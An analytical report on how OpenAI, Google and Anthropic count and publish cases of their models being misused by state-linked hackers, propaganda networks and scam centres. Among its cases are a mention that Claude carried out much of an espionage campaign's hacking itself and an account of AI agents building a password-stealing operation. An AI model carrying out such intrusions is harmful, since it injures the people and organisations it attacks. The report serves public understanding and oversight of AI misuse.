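# Malicious AI use that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report disrupting, 2024 to 2026

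## How a banned account becomes a published count

When staff at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic find someone using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to run fake news sites, defraud people or break into computers, they close the accounts. Every few months they publish some of what they found in what the industry calls threat reports, which supply much of what the public knows about the misuse of commercial AI. The reports also include counts of networks, groups and countries, but each company counts something different, and much misuse doesn't appear in any of the counts.

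OpenAI says its threat reporting began in February 2024, when it wrote about hackers working for governments. It published its first report on covert propaganda that May, when Facebook's owner, Meta, was already issuing threat reports every quarter (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, came out on October 8, 2026. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group also publishes a series, most recently *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2026, which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

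Most of the cases are influence operations, scams or cyber operations. A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who had ChatGPT write commentary that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news sites ran many of the pieces under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar, though OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. In one scam, a group very likely in Cambodia invented a dating agency called Klub Romantis, advertised it to young Indonesian men, and used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to flirt with them until they paid for a series of made-up "tasks". Among the cyber operations, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers a set of Chinese-language accounts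 whose users drafted polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, as bait for targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The users also got help debugging their hacking tools.

Categories of misuse are not standard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses seven, including surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale, without permission, to train a competing one.

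### From misuse to publication

A case has to survive several stages before it reaches the public, and something drops out at each.

Before a company can ban an account, someone has to notice the misuse. Much misuse looks like ordinary office work, and OpenAI puts "a meaningful share" of it in what it calls a gray zone, with requests such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. A careful user who makes only such requests may never be counted. Detection also depends on outside leads. OpenAI began looking into the Godsin author after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among those that supply its leads.

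On that page, Anthropic lists the ban fourth, after detecting, investigating and, where the evidence allows, attributing the activity. Only serious cases can follow that order, because Anthropic closes millions of accounts and nobody investigates each one. The company publishes the totals by half-year in its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the same page.

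| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and published two threat reports. In the August report, Anthropic (2025) promised "several recent examples" of misuse, and the November report covered a single espionage campaign. Even if the two reports described twenty cases in total, a generous estimate, that would be one published case for every 72,500 bans.

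That ratio does not measure the share of misuse that Anthropic discloses, because one case can involve many accounts and some of the August cases probably began before July. More important, the bans also cover people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and many of those people meant no harm. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned for each reason.

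The missing breakdown matters most for the last row, where bans rose nearly eightfold in six months. Two details suggest that enforcement changed, so the rise may not be entirely due to more malicious use. In the August 2025 edition, Anthropic described bans for breaking its Usage Policy; by January 2026, the description also covered the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The share of appeals that overturned a ban also rose from about 3% to nearly 11%, as one would expect if Anthropic were banning accounts more broadly and less accurately. The published cases also cover different periods from the half-yearly ban counts. The September 2026 report runs from December 2025 to August 2026, and a separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse runs from March 2025 to March 2026.

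After the ban, investigators try to link accounts to one another. An account they cannot link to anything is usually counted only in the ban total. Linking is a matter of judgement, which can raise or lower the number of operations reported. OpenAI treated users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan, as one operation because they were all producing material in support of the same alleged cult leader. The Godsin operation also counts as one, though it was a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that an account in a new Chinese network had posted the same images as a network the company reported the year before. OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient" to prove a connection, so the networks count as two operations, though they may have been one.

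After attribution, the company decides what to publish, and this step removes the ordinary cases. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It says it publishes them because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and because doing so helps other developers recognise the same patterns and gives governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI gives similar reasons. These are good reasons to choose instructive cases, but they make the published cases a poor sample of misuse overall. A routine romance scam may well go unreported because it adds nothing new, and a run of published cases of some new kind may mean only that investigators found it interesting.

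### Four units, four totals

The companies count in different units. Suppose a company closes 60 accounts in one month. Fifty belong to a fake-news network, nine to a scam centre, and one to a hacker in a group that security firms have followed for years. The company writes up the news network and the hacker.

| Unit | What it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The closing of one user account | 60 |
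| Operation, or network | A set of accounts that the developer thinks the same people run for the same purpose | 3 |
| Tracked group | A hacking or propaganda group that analysts follow under a fixed name | 1 |
| Case study | One operation or user that a report describes in detail | 2 |

If the scam centre comes back the next month with 200 new accounts and the developer bans them all, the running total of bans rises from 60 to 260. The number of operations stays at three unless the developer treats the return as a new operation. The other two figures do not change.

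OpenAI mostly counts operations, Google mostly counts the groups it tracks, and Anthropic publishes case studies. None of these units measures size. In one case, OpenAI banned a single account belonging to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a propaganda and harassment programme. Judging by those reports, the programme had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The case is one entry in the list, as is the Godsin author.

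Security firms each give their own names to the groups they track, so anyone adding up groups across companies has to match the names first. The users behind the Taiwan phishing emails overlapped with a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. Anthropic has added its own labels, such as GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage actor that others appear to know as Midnight Blizzard.

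Adding up operations has the same problem. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was the work of an actor OpenAI had reported in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The Anthropic case appears to be one in which a contractor ran fake social media personas for paying clients. Neither company had miscounted, but a reader who added their records together would get two operations with the same actor behind both. The overlap came to light only because, as OpenAI said, Anthropic had published enough detail for OpenAI's investigators to recognise the actor. If a report were vaguer, or one of the companies never published the case, nobody outside would know about the overlap.

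### Who did it

Attribution means judging who, or at least which country, is behind an operation. Occasionally users reveal their own role, as when people in the Cambodian dating scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". More often investigators rely on language, working hours and overlap with earlier reports. One set of users posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm, but OpenAI placed their accounts in mainland China because they typed in the simplified characters used there and kept mainland business hours. In the phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

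Language can reveal where people come from even when they try to hide it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham think tank, supposedly in Israel, whose promoters told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. The think tank's website still referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. Anthropic thinks another clue, the sophistication of an attack, no longer reveals much about the attacker, because AI lets individuals do what once took a state-sponsored team.

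The wording of these judgements matters as much as the country named. The companies may call an operation "potentially affiliated" with a known campaign, say it "likely" or "very likely" originated somewhere, or describe it as "consistent with" a government's interests, but they attach no probabilities to these phrases. Sometimes they decline to judge. The Korean-language hackers in the October 2025 report kept hours that fitted North Korea and resembled actors whom other analysts had tied to it, but OpenAI wrote that it could not make the attribution independently. Such a case counts towards the total but arguably not towards North Korea's share. In the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, four of the ten cases "likely" had a Chinese origin, but people who cite the figure second-hand can easily drop the "likely".

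An operation's country of origin also does not establish that a government was involved. The term "state-linked" is broad enough to cover both Chinese networks in the June 2026 report. The people behind one probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. For the other, OpenAI found signs of a link to the public security system but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

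### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI also publishes a score for influence operations. The score is based on *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Ben Nimmo that sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread. Nimmo later became a principal investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation spread | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese cartoons about US technology policy and tariffs, 2026 |
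| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Chinese posts about the South China Sea, 2025 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The sham think tank in Israel, 2026 (low end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news | The "Godsin" articles, 2026 (low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people pass it on | A Russian front organisation in Latin America, 2026 |
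| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | – |

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) rated none of the five operations it covered above Category 2. OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

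A score can turn out wrong. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, because the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to insert their material. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 a year later.

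A deeper objection is that the scale favors operations with wide reach. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that seek a mass audience but finds it inadequate for those that work by building relationships or becoming part of a community. An operator who befriends forty useful people could do real damage and still score 1 or 2. Anthropic had made much the same point about its own case of the contractor with fake personas. This criticism doesn't affect the counts, but it weakens any argument that low scores show the counted operations did not matter.

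### What every self-reported count leaves out

A developer can see only how people use its own models, and the people it bans often use other companies' models too. The Godsin author asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini. The Stop News operators wrote scripts with ChatGPT and made the videos with another company's tool, which OpenAI could not identify. Banning people from one service also may not end their operation. After OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of the network behind the South China Sea posts, a Philippine news site found part of that network still active on X.

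These counts leave out the misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers, because there is no account to close and the developer has no log to search. The Chinese law-enforcement programme relied partly on such models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back and asked ChatGPT to edit the status reports.

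Some developers of hosted models may not publish threat reports. No comparable series from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral is widely known, though some may exist. If a country's operators prefer those companies' models, the published counts will understate malicious AI use from that country.

The reports also do not compare the number of cases with the number of users or attempts, so nobody can calculate a rate. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. OpenAI also says that people use it to identify scams millions of times a month. Taken at face value, the two statements imply that scammers use ChatGPT for scams at least hundreds of thousands of times a month, but the report containing them describes a handful of scam networks.

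No outside party audits the reports. Outsiders can check what the operators posted in public, as VIGINUM did, but they can't check the conversations with the model or the cases the company left out. The company itself sometimes has to guess. OpenAI, for example, had little evidence of the Cambodian dating scam's income beyond the scammers' own boasts.

The companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI opened its October 2025 report with its advice to the US government on AI policy and the case for "democratic AI". Its June 2026 report was devoted to two Chinese networks, one stirring up anger about the data centers on which OpenAI's business depends and the other apparently connected to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. OpenAI said hardly anyone engaged with either, which suggests it is honest about reach, but a campaign that small against another industry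 might not have got its own report. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it had found was on its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. That may well be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding and is the only one able to check it.

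## OpenAI: from five state-linked users to thirty influence operations

OpenAI's record is the longest of the three. It starts in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that they had cut off five hacking groups working for governments: two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look up public information, translate texts and help with simple code. OpenAI judged that this gave them only a small advantage over the tools they already had.

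Later reports added propaganda, fraud and surveillance. The table counts one case for each operation or topic to which OpenAI gave its own write-up.

| Report | Cases | Type | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5 | Hacking groups | China (2), Iran, North Korea, Russia |
| May 2024 | 5 | Influence | Russia (2), China, Iran, Israel |
| August 2024 | 1 | Influence | Iran |
| October 2024 | About 10 | Influence, cyber | China, Iran, Russia and others |
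| February 2025 | About 8 | Influence, scams, surveillance, cyber, fake job applicants | China, Iran, Cambodia, Ghana, possibly North Korea |
| June 2025 | 10 | 5 influence, 2 cyber, 1 scam, 1 fake job applicants, 1 mixed | China (4), Russia, Iran, Cambodia, the Philippines, possibly North Korea |
| October 2025 | 7 | 3 cyber, 2 influence, 1 scams, 1 surveillance | China, Russia, Cambodia, Myanmar, Nigeria; one Korean-speaking group |
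| February 2026 | 7 | 4 influence, 2 scams, 1 targeting of US officials and analysts | China (2), Russia (2), Cambodia (2), one spread over several countries |
| June 2026 | 2 | Influence | China |
| July 2026 | 1 | Scam | Cambodia |
| August 2026 | 1 | Influence | Russia |
| October 2026 | 2 | Influence | Russia, Iran |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) are single-case posts that are easy to miss. The table also omits a September 2026 distillation case in which OpenAI counted over 15,000 accounts.

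Someone else could count the same reports and get slightly different numbers, because some chapters cover more than one group and some operations return after being exposed. OpenAI put two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, into one chapter of the June 2025 report. The scam chapter of the October 2025 report, which OpenAI also posted separately as *Scam operations* (2025), covers networks in three countries. STORM-2035, the Iranian operation from August 2024, has its own chapter in June 2025 under the heading "recidivist", and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian network that the company first exposed a year earlier.

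Counting web pages would be worse, because OpenAI has republished some chapters as separate pages with dates that don't match the original reports. *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) is dated June 1, but OpenAI announced the report it comes from on June 10.

### Three totals that do not make a series

OpenAI has given a running total three times. The third comes from Bot Mutiny's account of the October 2026 report.

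| Date | What OpenAI counted | Period | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "More than 20 operations and deceptive networks" disrupted | Since the start of 2024 | At least 2.2 |
| October 2025 | "Over 40 networks", "disrupted and reported" | Since February 2024 | At least 2.0 |
| October 2026 | 30 covert influence operations exposed | The last two and a half years | 1.0 |

The first two totals are too imprecise to confirm the steady two cases a month they seem to show. "More than 20" could mean anything from 21 to 29, and "over 40" anything from 41 to 49. OpenAI could therefore have added between 12 and 28 cases from one October to the next, or between one and just over two a month. The wording also changed, so the 2024 figure covers cases OpenAI disrupted, whether or not it published them, while the 2025 figure covers only those it disrupted and reported.

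The three cumulative totals are 20, 40 and then 30. The last counts only covert influence operations, leaving out scams, hacking and other misuse, so it doesn't continue the same series. Thirty looks about right for influence operations. The table has 20, counting returning networks once and excluding the October 2024 and February 2025 reports. Those two reports would have to supply the other ten, which is plausible given their length.

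The table gives a rough idea of how the 2025 series would have continued. Its rows add up to about 21 cases by October 2024 and about 46 by October 2025, in line with OpenAI's own totals. They reach about 59 by October 2026, which would mean about 25 new cases in the year to October 2025 and only 13 in the year after.

The halving in reported cases does not show that misuse halved, because OpenAI also changed how it reports. Up to February 2026 most reports were collections of seven or more cases. From June 2026 OpenAI wrote about one or two campaigns at a time, in much more detail. For its August post on the sham Israeli think tank, for example, OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. OpenAI may no longer publish minor cases that it would once have included in a collection. If so, the fall reflects an editorial decision,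 and outsiders cannot rule that out from what OpenAI has published.

### Who keeps turning up

China and Russia each appear in eight of the twelve reports, and Iran in seven. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, and the Iranian users in the latest report also connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The country counts therefore cover people who were willing to get around a block to use an American model.

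The Chinese cases are the most varied. They include hacking, propaganda and, according to OpenAI, attempts by Chinese government entities to get help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people labelled high-risk and Uyghur-related. In February 2026 OpenAI described a small set of accounts used to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a fake Hong Kong consulting firm, offering well-paid, vaguely described advisory work. OpenAI thought this resembled the way foreign intelligence services recruit, but could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

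The Russian cases are mostly propaganda, much of it against Ukraine and aimed at audiences in Europe, Africa and Latin America. In one February 2026 case, users had ChatGPT write posts for the channels of Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, and for accounts with no visible tie to it. One user also asked for help with a commercial plan for covert interference in Africa. The Iranian cases are mostly propaganda too.

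Cambodia appears in five reports, always in connection with scams. In the second Cambodian case of February 2026, scammers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They posed as at least six invented law firms, promised to recover the losses, and demanded fees in advance. They also set up a copy of the website where the FBI takes complaints about internet crime. OpenAI began investigating the July 2026 operation after a lead from WhatsApp. That operation combined investment, romance and gambling schemes with impersonation of the police.

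"Cambodia" in these cases means the place where the scammers worked. OpenAI said both February cases fitted public reporting on Chinese-led scam centres in the country. A tally by country records the fake dating agency as one Cambodian case, but its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and its victims were Indonesian.

Private companies also appear repeatedly in OpenAI's reports. A commercial firm called Stoic ran the Israeli operation in the May 2024 report, one of those covered in KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. OpenAI thought "Stop News" looked like the work of a marketing company. The Pakistani part of the campaign for the alleged cult leader involved an actor for hire. A private company probably ran one of the two Chinese networks of June 2026, and the Iranian operation of October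 2026 also looked like hired work. In such cases the country column gives the contractor's location, and the client may be in another country. OpenAI can read what a contractor types into ChatGPT, but it usually cannot see who hired the contractor.

### What a count of one can hide

The most important case in the February 2026 report shows most clearly why its seven cases shouldn't be treated as equal. It rests on one ChatGPT account, held by the user tied to Chinese law enforcement. The user's status reports described what the user called "cyber special operations". According to those reports, the programme had hundreds of staff working across scores of platforms and used dozens of tactics, including filing abusive complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, forging documents and posing as American officials to frighten critics.

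ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister and OpenAI's later ban were proper responses, but neither seems to have stopped the campaign. "Disrupted" overstates the result, since OpenAI only cut off one official's help with editing.

It is unclear how much of the programme was real, because the figures come from reports on the programme's own work, and people who write such reports have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI searched the open internet and found activity consistent with some of the tactics, against targets in China and abroad. This makes a large programme likely but does not confirm the number of staff.

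The same report gives full entries to the campaign for the alleged cult leader, whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and to the fake dating agency, which OpenAI thought was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. If OpenAI had missed the law-enforcement account, its total would have been only one lower, but the public would not have known about what may be the largest operation in the record.

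### How far the operations reached

The Breakout Scale ratings come closest to measuring the effect of influence operations, and recent ratings are higher. None of the five operations in May 2024 scored above Category 2. In February 2026 the cult-leader campaign and the "Dr Manuel Godsin" articles reached the low end of Category 4, and in October 2026 OpenAI gave one Category 4 rating and its first Category 5. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, still describes most of the campaigns OpenAI tracks as low-impact, with few rated above Category 1 or 2.

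OpenAI named the Category 5 operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research group called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators appear to have controlled it and used it mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also meddled in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, according to Johnson, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied this.

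The operators claimed that in the same month they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a villain. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

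OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their boasts "cannot be taken at face value". The high rating is also based on press stories, fact-checks and official denials, which anyone can look up. These are good evidence that the fakes got noticed, but much weaker evidence that the fakes changed anyone's mind about Ukraine, and a denial may have reached more people than the original recording.

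The rating is also weak evidence of how much AI helped. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of the center's research themselves. OpenAI said the operation resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

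The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used the model more heavily. Its operators polished long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Another was the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

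OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed, Category 2. It also concluded from the 30 influence operations it reported that operations placing material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This sounds right, though it is partly true by definition if OpenAI measures reach on the Breakout Scale, where an operation earns a Category 4 by getting into mainstream news. The cult-leader campaign was rated Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions.

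OpenAI now writes up fewer cases and may be choosing the striking ones, so I would not read the higher ratings as a trend. One of the 2026 reports also covered a campaign that got no further than Category 1.

### What the models added

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that its models were not giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. Attackers were adding AI to tools and routines they already had, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) also reported. The conclusion is based on the accounts that investigators caught, such as those of Russian-speaking criminals refining malware and the Chinese-speaking phishers debugging their tools. It does not cover hackers who escaped notice or work that people finished elsewhere. It is also dated, since a month later Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking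 itself.

For propaganda, the February 2026 report has better evidence that AI was not the deciding factor. The Rybar-linked users generated comments in batches, and different accounts then posted them. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. Since the same model had written them all, OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the posting accounts. This comes closer to a controlled experiment than anything else in these reports, although the texts differed too.

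OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This estimate has a weaker basis, since it comes from OpenAI's own reading of its usage data and the company did not publish a method. It probably errs in OpenAI's favour, because requests to check a suspicious message are easier to count than requests from scammers. The fake lawyers in Cambodia, for example, mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages, which looks like ordinary use until an investigator connects the accounts. "Up to" also makes three the top of the range, so the true ratio could be much lower.

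### The data-center report

The June 2026 report is the best test of whether OpenAI's interests affect what it publishes. The report describes two Chinese networks. "Data Center Bandwagon" told Americans that AI data centers were raising their electricity bills, and "Tech and Tariffs" attacked American technology policy. OpenAI rated the activity Category 1.

OpenAI acknowledged this and explained why it published anyway. It said the campaigns mattered because they showed Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. It also cited a precedent from 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a rare-earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas. The network later targeted two other firms in the industry. Because the tactic has been used before, an early warning is useful even if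 the first attempts fail.

Still, part of the report does not seem to be about model misuse. It includes a set of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none appeared to have posted anything written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" because they repeatedly promoted that campaign's accounts and because accounts from both sets once quoted the same stranger within a few hours. The link is reasonable, but OpenAI probably included the accounts because they attacked the company.

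The electricity campaign raises another difficulty because it concerned a real issue. The operators took material on rising power prices from a legitimate regional newspaper and posted links to genuine news stories. They posed as ordinary Americans, but many Americans were already making the same argument. OpenAI acknowledged this and called the debate legitimate.

In May, a month before the report, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that opposition to data centers was not "organic" and suggested that some of it could be linked to foreign money, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. OpenAI's findings don't really support that claim, since almost nobody engaged with the posts, but a headline about Chinese accounts and data centers could easily give the impression that they do.

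Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, doubted that the campaign was a serious effort. He told The Executive Brief that Chinese work with AI had been "interesting but not effective", and questioned whether China would use OpenAI if it seriously wanted to shift the debate. OpenAI found the choice ironic and could not explain it. If Linvill is right, more capable Chinese operators may be using Chinese models, where OpenAI cannot see them, and the ones it catches may be the less serious. The law-enforcement programme, which used locally run models, is consistent with this.

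## Google: state-backed groups that used Gemini

OpenAI's investigators usually start with a suspicious account and try to work out who is behind it, whereas Google's analysts mostly start with state-backed hacking and propaganda groups they already follow. They know some of the infrastructure each group uses and look for the same technical traces among Gemini users. When they find a match, they review the group's prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. Google therefore counts the groups and countries that used Gemini, rather than the operations it caught.

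This method works even when nobody asks for anything suspicious. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the source of nearly all the company's tallies, describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to draft cover letters and look up average salaries. Any job-seeker might do the same, but Google knew who was asking and concluded that the group was probably helping North Koreans get IT jobs at Western companies under false identities. The Chinese hackers' questions read like those of an IT administrator. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Alex Delamotte of the security firm SentinelOne pointed out that hackers can get plenty of useful code from a model without breaking its rules.

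Google's count misses groups that its analysts don't know about and known groups that hide their identity well. It also leaves out most scammers, because it covers only government-backed hackers and influence groups. Google discussed criminals only briefly, mostly describing chatbots advertised on underground forums, and did not say how many criminals had used Gemini.

The total includes any group that used Gemini, whether or not the use did any harm. It includes the Russian hacking groups, although Google thought most of their use looked benign.

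### The January 2025 tallies

The January 2025 figures cover only the web version of Gemini. Google gave no dates for its "period of analysis", but a spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024. Google's analysts found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini and gave separate figures for four of those countries.

| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | Share of influence groups' prompts |
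|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 | Three quarters |
| China | Over 20 | 3 | Not given |
| North Korea | 9 | Not given | Not given |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | Not given |

The four countries alone account for at least 44 hacking groups. If "more than 20 countries" means at least 21, then at least 17 other countries, which Google did not name, had one or more groups each, and the total is at least 61. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* wrongly attributed 40-odd groups to the four countries and at least 16 others combined.

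The ranking also depends on whether one counts groups or their use of Gemini. China had about twice as many hacking groups as Iran, but Google called the Iranian hackers the heaviest users. Among influence groups, Iran's eight sent three quarters of the prompts. Google did not say how the remaining quarter was split among Chinese, Russian and any other groups.

A few groups accounted for much of the use, so the country figures partly reflect the habits of one or two groups. APT42, an Iranian group known for phishing, accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use of Gemini. A propaganda group that Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE produced about three quarters of the Chinese influence activity. Half of the Russian influence activity came from a group linked to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government, and about 40% came from actors tied to organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny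 Prigozhin once controlled.

Google also did not say how many groups it tracks in each country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nine North Korean groups are nearly all of those it tracks or a small share.

### Why Iran led and Russia hardly appeared

Google said it was unclear why Russian hackers used Gemini so little, but suggested possible reasons. They may avoid Western platforms for fear of being monitored, use AI tools from Russian firms, run models on their own machines, or prefer other Western models. Any of these would keep their Gemini use low even if they used AI as much as other hackers.

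Later evidence supports this. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, attacking Ukraine with malware that relied on Qwen, a Chinese model. The hackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Google would not have found this by searching Gemini's users. Russia also appears in slightly more of OpenAI's reports than Iran does.

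Google did not explain the heavy Iranian use. Iranian groups may have found Gemini useful for translating between Farsi, Hebrew and English, which they often asked it to do. They may also have been easier to identify. Google's November 2025 update describes an Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros (also called MuddyWater), that gave Gemini a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign. One mistake is weak evidence about Iranian hackers in general, but a count like Google's will tend to undercount careful groups relative to careless ones.

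### Five updates, no second tally

Google has published five updates since, in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. In the first three, analysts named individual groups but did not repeat the tallies. These are the state-linked hacking groups they named as using AI or trying to get access to it:

| Update | China | Iran | North Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | APT41 | APT42, TEMP.Zagros | UNC1069, UNC4899 | APT28 |
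| February 2026 | APT31, APT41, Temp.HEX, UNC795 | APT42 | UNC2970 | None named |
| May 2026 | APT27, UNC2814, UNC5673, UNC6201 | None named | APT45 | None named |

Google also described some groups without naming them, including Chinese ones in November 2025 and Russian ones in May 2026. In February 2026 it named one hacking group, UNC6418, without linking it to a country. Google listed the same four countries behind influence operations in its February and May updates: China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

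These names are only examples, so they can't be read as a continuation of the January 2025 figures. Those figures counted at least 44 hacking groups from the four countries, and the later naming of six and then five doesn't show that the number fell. Iran had the heaviest users in 2024 but no named hacking group in May 2026, which probably reflects the choice of examples more than any change in Iranian use.

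Some of the names may also refer to the same group. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that UNC5673 had "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX, which it had listed separately in February.

The other numbers in the updates measure different things. The November 2025 list has five malware families with AI features. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that companies and researchers around the world had frequently tried to copy Gemini by sending it large numbers of prompts, over 100,000 in one campaign. In May 2026, Google reported that APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws.

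Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 8, 2026 update, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers spies, criminals and influence operators, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). The case that drew the most attention involved a financially motivated criminal who, CyberInsider reported, had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

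The November 2026 update covers Russian-speaking hackers, a China-linked group building an automated attack system, and a suspected North Korean group with fake recruiter profiles. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that it also covers a commercial contractor who was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts.

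Neither edition seems to include a new tally by country. Google's only full tally is therefore the one for 2024, which is not enough to show a trend.

A second tally might not be very useful by now. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September 2026 that every attacker probably used AI in some way and had benefited from it. If so, a new count would mainly show which groups still used Gemini and had failed to hide it.

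### How Google's judgement changed

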